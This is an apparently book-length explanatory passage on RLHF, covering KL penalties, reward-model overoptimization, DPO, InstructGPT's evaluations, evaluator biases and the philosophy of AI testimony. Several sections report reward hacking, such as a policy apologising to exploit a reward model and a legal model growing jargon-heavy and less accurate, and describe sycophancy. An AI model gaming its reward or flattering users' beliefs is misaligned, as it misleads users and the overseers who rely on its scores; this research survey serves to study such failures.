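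Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety because its single weight controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the starting model. Removing the penalty makes the loss worse, since, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, the best policy without a penalty always gives the top-scoring answer. Slocum and colleagues instead propose separate weights. A developer could then set the weight on variety to 1, which restores the 70/30 split when both answers start out equally likely, and keep the weight on following the starting model low. In their experiments, a setting between this and the standard one worked best.

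Amplifying the majority can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that if the minority's choices are random errors, giving them less weight works like a majority vote. But the scores do not distinguish errors from considered opinions, so training amplifies the majority in both cases.

Real training should stop well short of this optimum. InstructGPT's policy wrote only about eight answers to each prompt, and PPO can reinforce only what the policy writes. PPO's adjustments are also small, and making one answer more likely affects others because they all depend on the same parameters. The figure of 4,800 to 1 therefore shows which way training pushes the policy but doesn't predict how far it will go. There is evidence that the direction is right. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites several studies in which reinforcement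 learning made a model's outputs less diverse, as well as OpenAI's finding that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration on question answering, so that the probabilities it gave to answers matched its accuracy less well.

### Overoptimization

A policy that maximises the score also exploits errors in it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made early measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people for enough judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's reward model as a "gold" judge instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then trained policies to raise a proxy's score, without a KL penalty, and checked the results against the gold judge.

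The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this curve fitted the results of reinforcement learning:

gold score = *d* (*a* − *b* log *d*)

The peak comes where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. Gao and colleagues could keep *a* constant across proxies of different sizes and change only *b*. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize noticeably faster.

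Random error explains part of this. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same variance. When an answer scores unusually high, half of its advantage then comes, on average, from quality and half from noise. True quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly. Since the gold score eventually fell, Gao and colleagues infer that the noise did not fit this description or that something else contributed, such as errors that appear only when the policy reaches unusual answers.

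Training on an imperfect reward model does not necessarily make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer, and so still ranks the answers correctly. Errors do damage when they favour a kind of answer the policy can learn to produce. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which a policy can exploit by apologising.

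*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a severe failure in a model trained to answer legal questions. The proxy reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4.

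More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the improvement in true reward that any policy can achieve in a simplified model:

gain ≤ *σ* √( 2 · min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } )

Here *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, *σ* is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and *p* is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because *M* comparisons can cover at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt, and the best of *n* draws from a bell curve lies roughly *σ*√(2 log *n*) above the average. If *p* is 1%, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 14%.

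Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on up to 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. They report that it explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. They advise developers to let *K* grow in step with log(*pM*), because a smaller *K* wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this may depend on their settings. The finding is compatible with InstructGPT's poor ratings at *β* = 0, since a penalty can stop a run of fixed length from going past the peak.

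Retraining the reward model on new comparisons also slows overoptimization, but less with each round, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Kaufmann and colleagues describe other remedies, such as combining several reward models or maximising the reward only up to a threshold. They also cite McKinney and colleagues, who found that a reward model trained alongside one policy may fail when developers use it to train a new policy.

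Both sets of measurements use the gold judge's scores as the true measure of quality. Gao's judge was trained on the judgements of InstructGPT's evaluators, so it would share their common mistakes. If most of them mistook the blanket answer for a correct explanation, the gold score would rise as the policy learned to give that answer, and the measurements would show no overoptimization.

### Direct preference optimization

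Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It turns the formula for the best policy around. If a policy is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal *β* log(*π*/*π*₀) plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The number cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the Bradley–Terry loss can be written with the policy's own probabilities, where *w* is the answer that the evaluator preferred and *l* the other:

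loss = −log *σ*( *β* log[ *π*(*w* | *x*) / *π*₀(*w* | *x*) ] − *β* log[ *π*(*l* | *x*) / *π*₀(*l* | *x*) ] )

(Here *σ* is the logistic function again.) Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against the starting model.

DPO is simpler to run, but it has the same optimum, so Slocum and colleagues' result about majorities applies to it as well. When they asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it kept using the same name for the doctor. DPO also overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

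### Evaluators' preferences among the finished models

A rising reward does not show that people would prefer the new answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the final system with fresh human judgements, prompts designed to cause failures, and checks on safety and calibration.

Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Evaluators preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prefix that included examples of following instructions, evaluators still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. Evaluators also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the largest GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size.

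InstructGPT learned from demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning, so comparing it with GPT-3 does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations, which suggests that the later stages of training improved it considerably. Those stages also took relatively little computation, since training the largest InstructGPT required 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

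The test prompts might have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change much.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks with instructions. InstructGPT beat the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The collections consist largely of tasks such as classification and question answering, whose answers a program can check. These tasks were only a small part of customers' requests, so a model can learn to give correct short answers and still do badly at what most of these customers wanted.

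### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

On closed-domain tasks such as summarising, evaluators found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT's answers were also more often suitable for a customer assistant, and more often kept to explicit limits such as a maximum number of paragraphs. Sexual content, violence and the other faults on the evaluators' list were too rare for a reliable comparison.

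For open questions, Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA. Many of its 817 questions invite a popular misconception, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer can be true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". The table shows the answers' scores from specially trained models.

| Parameters | True, GPT-3 | True, InstructGPT | True and informative, GPT-3 | True and informative, InstructGPT |
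|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31% | 30% | 19% | 29% |
| 6 billion | 22% | 48% | 19% | 46% |
| 175 billion | 28% | 71% | 25% | 69% |

The improvement was more modest in human evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues call it "small but significant" in one place, but elsewhere they write that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was an exception and did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. In the automatic scores, this model did worse only when answers were scored for truth alone.

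The pretraining term may be responsible. Without it, the smallest policy gave true answers 55% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 52% of the time, far above both models in the table. Continued training on web text may have restored some of the misconceptions in that text, but one result at one model size is weak evidence for this.

The results on toxicity depended on the instruction. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for a respectful continuation of a text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic. When asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, as one would expect of a model that follows instructions better. Of the models that people rated, the one trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but people liked its continuations least.

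InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 in tests that used pairs of sentences differing in one detail, such as whether the mechanic who finished a repair is "he" or "she". The tests measured how evenly a model divides its probability between the two sentences. When the researchers added an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT's probabilities became less even, which counts as more bias. The measure is crude because it counts any strong preference as bias, even if the preferred sentence is not a stereotype.

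### Testing on new evaluators

The unscreened evaluators had a similar preference for InstructGPT, which is some evidence that the model does not please only the people who trained it.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the reward model in a similar way. They divided their evaluators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested these on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of evaluators seen in training 72.4% of the time, and those of unseen evaluators 69.6% of the time. (An appendix gives the two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Guessing would be right half the time, so most of what the reward models had learned carried over to new people. But the unseen evaluators had passed the same screening test and used the same instructions, so the result doesn't show how well the reward model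 would predict the wider public's choices.

The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% is almost the same as the rate at which pairs of evaluators agreed, 72.6%. Whether a reward model could do much better depends on why evaluators disagree. If they disagree because each makes occasional, independent mistakes, a reward model that always identified the choice a careful evaluator would make would predict about 84% of their actual choices. No reward model could exceed about 73% if evaluators instead guess whenever a comparison is hard.

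### Approval and correctness

Evaluators' approval is good evidence that an answer seems fitting to people like them, but it is evidence of correctness only as far as they can recognise mistakes. They could check a summary against its source, so the fall in invented content from 41% to 21% deserves more trust than a general preference would. On an open question, evaluators who believe a mistaken blanket answer will not mark it down in the final test, and new evaluators who share the belief would not expose the error. Their approval may even reward the model for repeating what they believe, a tendency known as sycophancy.

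A preference is also relative, so InstructGPT could be preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time and still give many false answers, as long as GPT-3's were worse. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 gave a rambling answer about the flavour of enlightenment. InstructGPT's orderly answer was that some experts believe a sock helps the brain to leave its altered state, though no hard scientific evidence supports such theories. This answer reads better but still accepts the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

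In the paper's own results, the evaluators' approval missed a large difference in accuracy. They liked the policies trained with and without the pretraining term about equally, but at the largest size the policy without it scored 18 points lower on SQuADv2, a test with its own answer key. The customers' prompts seldom resembled that test, so the evaluators had little chance to notice the difference.

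## What the evaluators' beliefs add to the model's outputs

InstructGPT's evaluators wrote answers for the model to imitate and ranked answers that models had written. Their beliefs reached the finished model through both the written answers and the rankings, and the reward model extended the rankings to prompts that no evaluator saw. Writing and ranking do not pass on every belief equally well. For example, they would not pass on an evaluator's belief that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases and the same evaluator's belief that an explanation for a child should be short and warm to the same degree.

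### From belief to output

Our evaluator can write the blanket answer himself as a demonstration, and supervised fine-tuning then makes his words more probable, including the mistake. Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained on them 16 times over. After the first pass the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not trained on, but further passes still improved its reward scores and people's ratings. They chose the final version by its reward scores, so the comparisons had some influence even on this stage.

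His mistake about the phases affects only one or two of the 13,000 prompts, and it competes with the many correct explanations in GPT-3's pretraining text. His belief about tone affects every answer he writes for a child, and if his colleagues share it, the model trains on many consistent examples.

Evaluators' beliefs about what people want from a model also influenced its outputs through the prompts. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so for the first InstructGPT models the evaluators had to write some. They invented tasks, wrote instructions with sample answers, and wrote prompts for uses customers had described when applying for access.

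An evaluator who compares outputs cannot add a sentence to them. If he is mistaken about the cause of the Moon's phases and all the outputs give the true cause, he will think they are all wrong and rank them on other grounds, such as tone, so his mistake will not affect the ranking. His belief about tone can affect more rankings, because almost any set of answers varies in length and warmth.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, call the differences among a dataset's answers its "measurable preferences". They compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose evaluators had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to write four answers with diverse values, and differed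 more in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice. How the answers are generated determines which of the evaluators' beliefs can show up in their choices.

If our evaluator does put the blanket answer first, training will adjust the reward model to give higher scores to some feature of that answer. A preference for short sentences helps predict many other rankings, while the claim about the Earth's shadow helps predict very few, so training will tend to strengthen the preference for short sentences. A ranking based on a factual mistake can therefore become a preference about style. On a new prompt about the tides, that preference can still affect the reward model's scores, but the belief about the Moon hardly matters. We should therefore expect evaluators to influence a model's style more than its factual claims, except where a mistake affects many prompts, as a habit of trusting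 confident answers would.

### How much information the rankings contain

A strict ranking of nine outputs is one of 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so it carries at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits. If all of InstructGPT's rankings had been this long, their total information would be at most

33,207 × log₂(9!) ≈ 613,000 bits ≈ 77 kilobytes

Ties raise the number of possible verdicts on nine outputs to 7,087,261 and the limit to about 94 kilobytes. If every ranking had covered only four outputs, the limit without ties would be about 19 kilobytes.

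The real amount must be lower still, because evaluators sometimes guess, and a guess contains no information about their beliefs. Many verdicts also add little because they are predictable. Almost anyone, for example, would rank a sensible answer above gibberish.

77 kilobytes of plain text is about 13,000 English words, while the reward model's 6 billion parameters take up 12 gigabytes at two bytes each. The demonstrations could hold much more information than the rankings. If they averaged 100 words, they would total about 8 megabytes, or perhaps 2 after compression. The 256,000 answers that the policy generated during reinforcement learning do not raise the limit, because the reward model scored them without further information from the evaluators.

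The rankings therefore carried too little information to have taught InstructGPT astronomy, law or French, but a small amount of information can change behaviour widely. If a model can already answer in both prose and lists, one bit is enough to choose between them, and that choice affects every answer. Twenty bits are enough to choose one option from a million.

InstructGPT's behaviour outside its main training data fits this account. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote one in French. InstructGPT also explained the purpose of a list in a piece of code, though not quite correctly. French and code made up a tiny part of the training data, so InstructGPT seems to have learned to follow instructions in general, using abilities that GPT-3 already had. The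 evidence is informal because the researchers picked prompts to illustrate the behaviour. InstructGPT also often replied in English to requests in other languages.

Movva and colleagues measured how much a few labels can affect a reward model. They used data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, and found that visitors often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. A reward model trained on this data scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed the verdicts on the 1,000 comparisons that showed this preference most strongly and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its scores for other abilities stayed within the margin of error. A thousand two-way verdicts hold only 125 bytes, although the choice of which to reverse also contributed information.

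### The claim that RLHF only selects

If the rankings contain so little information, perhaps RLHF mostly selects among answers that pretraining had already supplied. This is trivially true in one sense, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, and the formula for the best policy only reweights those probabilities. At InstructGPT's *β* of 0.02, a score advantage of about 0.28 is enough to offset starting odds of a million to one against an answer. In practice, PPO reinforces only what the policy writes, so an answer that rare would almost never get a score. The claim becomes interesting if it means that the answers people prefer were already common in the pretrained model's output, or among its most probable options.

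*LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known argument that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format and style to use. Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. People judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Later in 2023, Lin and colleagues compared pretrained models with their further-trained versions word by word. The two usually ranked the same next word first, and most of the differences concerned style. Both studies show that pretraining supplies a great deal, but *LIMA* did not use RLHF, and changing a few words can reverse an answer's meaning.

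More recently, *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected answers to 96 prompts from 105 models and tracked how several open models' answers changed across the stages of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the other models' most common choice rose from 23% before supervised fine-tuning to 54% after it. A measure of the distance between its answers and the other models' fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 during that stage, and only to 2.15 after DPO and reinforcement learning. Part of the first drop came from the model learning to answer at all.

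The pretrained models already favoured the popular answers. When the researchers took about six leading candidates in each category, each pretrained model ranked the most common one first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning left this figure at 68% but raised the winning candidate's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. This is close to what the selection claim predicts. However, open models of this kind learn largely from text and verdicts that other models produce, so the result is evidence about stages of training more than about human evaluators.

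The word "serendipity" was an exception. When asked about 200 times to pick a word, the pretrained OLMo model never chose it. The model began choosing it after supervised fine-tuning, although the word is rare in the data for OLMo's later training. DPO then cut the word's share of answers to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%. Further training can thus make a very rare answer common, even with few examples of it in the training data.

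*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that pretraining supplies every habit. In a small OLMo 2 model, a measure of the vocabulary of denial that chatbots use when they describe themselves stayed flat over four trillion tokens of pretraining. The text included conversations with chatbots, so training on them was evidently not enough to give this model the habit.

Selection can also change which facts a model states, even if no evaluator knows those facts. Suppose evaluators prefer answers that sound like an encyclopedia to answers that sound like an internet forum. Training then makes the encyclopedic style more likely, and may also make the model more likely to state facts found in encyclopedias, because the style and the facts occurred together in the pretraining text. This could explain part of InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA, but nobody has shown that it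 does.

### What evaluators reward

Even if RLHF only selects among outputs, the evaluators decide which ones it selects. Movva and colleagues looked for evaluators' preferences in seven datasets of paired answers, after removing most questions with objectively correct answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the difference within each pair. A small network then described each difference using about four of 32 features, and a language model put the features into words. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

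| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in the chance of winning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
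| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary reward model does. Some of Community Alignment's evaluators gave reasons for their choices, and about 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the features that distinguished the two answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

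Some of the preferences probably reflect the evaluators' instructions. OpenAI asked its evaluators to reward responses for admitting uncertainty. Anthropic's evaluators judged helpfulness for themselves, and they marked such responses down. Movva and colleagues cite other work in which training on Anthropic's data made models overconfident.

The result for sustainability shows how hard it is to infer a belief from a preference. The examples suggest that the evaluators found the topic irrelevant because the users had asked about something else. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since 75% of the evaluators described themselves as politically left-leaning or in the centre. A reward model that misses the context of the request could mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it. The method finds correlations, so it cannot show that a feature caused the evaluators' choice,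 but a reward model can learn from a correlation as well as from a cause.

### Overused words

Evaluators may have contributed to chatbots' frequent use of words such as "delve" and "intricate", a small but measurable effect. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. One version was only pretrained, while the other had further training that included DPO. The further-trained version used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the pretrained one. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 per million to 51, though 0.6 represents only one or two occurrences. The further-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one, and 813 of these were also more frequent than in the human-written abstracts.

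Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts in which one version had many of the words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia where English is widely used, because companies often hire evaluators there. Almost half of the ratings failed the quality checks. In the remaining 4,039, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

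Training could turn even this slight preference into heavy overuse. Under the formula for the best policy, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the favoured version by (0.524/0.476)^(1/*β*). That factor is about 2.6 when *β* is 0.1 and about 120 when *β* is 0.02.

The preference is less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test gives *p* < 0.01, but it treats all ratings as independent even though each person gave up to twenty. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and reported a highly significant estimate of 0.524 (*z* = 33.2). That *z* value tests the estimate against 0, but a person with no preference would score 0.5. With the same standard error, the *z* value against 0.5 is about 1.5, which is not significant.

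An earlier experiment by the same researchers, in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found no significant overall preference either. Participants in India gave 607 ratings of pairs of abstracts, in which one abstract contained words that ChatGPT overuses. They slightly preferred the abstracts without these words and disliked those with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with chatbots. The study does make some other explanations less likely, because the words were much rarer in collections of scientific papers, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and were not especially common in any regional variety of English that the researchers checked.

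Comparing the two Llama versions shows that training after pretraining increased the use of these words, but it cannot separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the preferences. Juzek and Ward suggest that if evaluators did favour the words, they may have been skimming unfamiliar text and taking scholarly vocabulary as a sign of quality. The model would then have picked up the evaluators' belief about what good writing looks like, and they might not have noticed that they were acting on it.

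### Opinions and inherited values

The political and social opinions that models express also change after pretraining. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of different groups of people. Pretrained models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. InstructGPT's evaluators were also well educated, but the published survey of them covers neither income nor politics. The change could equally come from the demonstrations, or from researchers' instructions about what an assistant should say.

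A reward model can also have values that its evaluators did not give it, because it starts as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and others on Meta's Llama. Each reward model scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study then compared the scores for words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", with the scores for words they associate with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

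Reward models built on Llama scored words of agency higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models scored words of communion higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. The two groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized effect. The Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five words of communion and no words of agency, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models. Even before any preference training, the pretrained Gemma and Llama models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

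These reward models had different training histories, so the researchers also built new ones on Gemma and Llama, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models from other researchers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

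The evaluators' verdicts were identical, so they can't explain the remaining differences. This is consistent with the limited information in comparisons, since the answers to questions they leave open depend on the pretrained model. Pretraining therefore influences the final model through both the policy's starting point and the reward model. The KL penalty doesn't correct values that the reward model has inherited.

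The experiment is limited by its one-word answers, which are far from ordinary use, although Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in longer answers. Their new reward models also started from versions of Gemma and Llama that had already had further training. The results show that comparisons do change inherited values. As training went on, the Gemma reward model's scores rose for words such as "choice", and the Llama model's rose for "families" and "marriages".

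### Whether an answer expresses the evaluators' beliefs

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases. Whether this expresses the evaluators' belief depends on what we mean by "express".

We might mean that the evaluators' belief caused the model's answer, in the sense that the model would have answered differently if the evaluators had known better. Usually nobody can check this for a single answer, because it would require collecting new verdicts and retraining the model. Movva and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind when they reversed labels.

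We might mean that a reader could use the answer to estimate what the evaluators believed. Suppose a model gives the false explanation 6% of the time if most of its evaluators believed it, and 4% of the time if they didn't. The answer is then weak evidence of their belief: a reader who starts out 30% confident that most of them believed the explanation should become about 39% confident after seeing the answer once.

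An evaluator's belief can influence a model's answer even when we can learn almost nothing about the belief from that answer. For example, an evaluator may prefer an incorrect explanation of astronomy because they believe it or because it uses simpler language, and the ranking would be the same. An answer can also be evidence of a belief that did not cause it. Evaluators and writers on the web pick up the same popular misconceptions, so if a model learned one in pretraining, we have some reason to think its evaluators hold it too.

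Finally, we might mean that the evaluators assert what the chatbot says, which would require them to put it forward as true and take responsibility for it. An evaluator who ranks the blanket answer above the false and rude one asserts only that it is better, and may know that both are wrong. Writing a demonstration is closer to assertion, but the evaluator is still writing words for a model to say to someone else, much like a speechwriter, who can draft a sentence she doesn't believe.

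### Testimony or an instrument's reading

Philosophers call it testimony when we learn something because someone tells us. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three reasons why most theories deny that a chatbot can testify.

- Testifiers intend to convey what they say, and these theories assume that chatbots have no intentions.
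- We can hold testifiers responsible for the truth of what they say. Sanford Goldberg observes that if a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but not the computer.
- We can trust testifiers, and they can betray our trust. According to Annette Baier and Karen Jones, we can only rely on a machine.

If only people can testify, one might look for a chatbot's testifiers among the people behind it, but the evaluators are poor candidates. They help to build the chatbot, and Freiman cites Gloria Origgi's view that someone who trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it. But the evaluators did not intend to tell the parent anything about the Moon, and most of them never saw the question or the answer. They can fairly be held responsible for careless verdicts, though the company decided how to use them.

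Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony". She accepts that passengers can learn train times from them, and that discovering the voice is automatic need not undermine the passengers' reasons for belief. But someone drew up the timetable behind the announcement and can answer for it. Normally no one has checked a chatbot's sentence about the Moon before the parent reads it, so the parent has less reason to believe it than a passenger has to believe the announcement.

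On Jennifer Lackey's account, someone testifies if they intend to convey information or if others can reasonably take their communication as conveying it. A chatbot's answer could meet the second condition, but Lackey restricts testimony to persons. Without that restriction, the answer would count as testimony whatever the evaluators believed, though their beliefs would still affect how reliable it was.

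Another possibility is to treat the answer as the reading of an instrument that the evaluators calibrate. A user would then need to know how well the evaluators' verdicts tracked the truth on questions like hers, just as someone using a thermometer needs to know over what range it is accurate. Freiman objects that theories of instruments deal with signs and indicators, while a chatbot produces statements in ordinary language. Another difficulty is that RLHF calibrates the model to the evaluators' approval, which is only partly a measure of truth. The reward model is more like an instrument, because it gives a single number that estimates which answer people would prefer, and researchers can check its accuracy against people's actual choices.

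Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". An output counts as AI-testimony if it states a proposition, the technology generates and delivers it without another human's direct involvement, and people experience it as similar to a human's statement. He intends the concept to be compatible with theories that reserve ordinary testimony for persons, so it doesn't require a chatbot to have intentions or deserve trust.

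This category describes ordinary chatbot answers well, since the evaluators have finished their work before the user asks anything. It leaves open how to divide responsibility among the evaluators, the designers and the company. That depends partly on whether the evaluators were extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence or exercising authority. An answer that repeats an evaluator's demonstration word for word is a difficult borderline case, because a person composed the statement and only its delivery was automatic. Such an answer resembles Fricker's station announcement, and the evaluator who wrote it bears more responsibility for its truth than one who ranked it first.

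## When evaluators are mistaken about what is correct

An evaluator who thinks that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases will prefer the wrong explanation in good faith. Whether this affects the finished model depends largely on how many other evaluators make the same kind of mistake.

### When numbers help

Suppose five evaluators judge which of two explanations is true. Each is right 70% of the time, and they err independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

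10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If each evaluator is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, so the panel does worse than any of its members. Larger panels strengthen both effects. A majority of 101 evaluators is almost always right if each is right 70% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785.

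The calculation fails if the evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a popular misconception misleads most people. Each evaluator is still right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of five is right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and accuracy levels off at about 80% for larger panels, because a large panel is almost always wrong on the questions where most people are misled.

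### How a reward model combines verdicts

InstructGPT's researchers usually collected only one verdict on each comparison, but the reward model predicts thousands of verdicts with the same parameters, so it behaves somewhat like a large vote. Suppose that 1,000 comparisons each pair a true explanation with a false one, and that the model can detect a feature that the true ones share. If 70% of the verdicts favour the true explanation, the fitted model scores it 0.85 higher than the false one. The 300 mistaken verdicts make this gap smaller but don't reverse it.

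If 60% of the verdicts favour the false explanation, the reward gap is 0.41 in its favour, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it. With a *β* of 0.1, the best policy would give the false explanation 98% of the time if the model initially gives the true and false explanations equally often.

Evaluators' mistakes can reinforce one another even when they concern unrelated facts. One evaluator may accept a confident error about the Moon, another a confident error about contract law, and a third a confident error about a medicine. Their false beliefs differ, but all three judgements favour confident wording, and the reward model can learn to reward it.

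### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording hides factual errors. They used models of that year, now several generations old, to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly, and used other instructions to vary the complexity of the language.

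The experiment covered 1,500 outputs. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the text was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language didn't skew the crowdworkers' judgements of fact in this way.

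Assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, since better answers may sound more assertive. To estimate true errors, Hosking and colleagues checked the facts themselves while testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues measured how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented the request, had a much smaller effect. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to score refusals lower than answers with factual errors.

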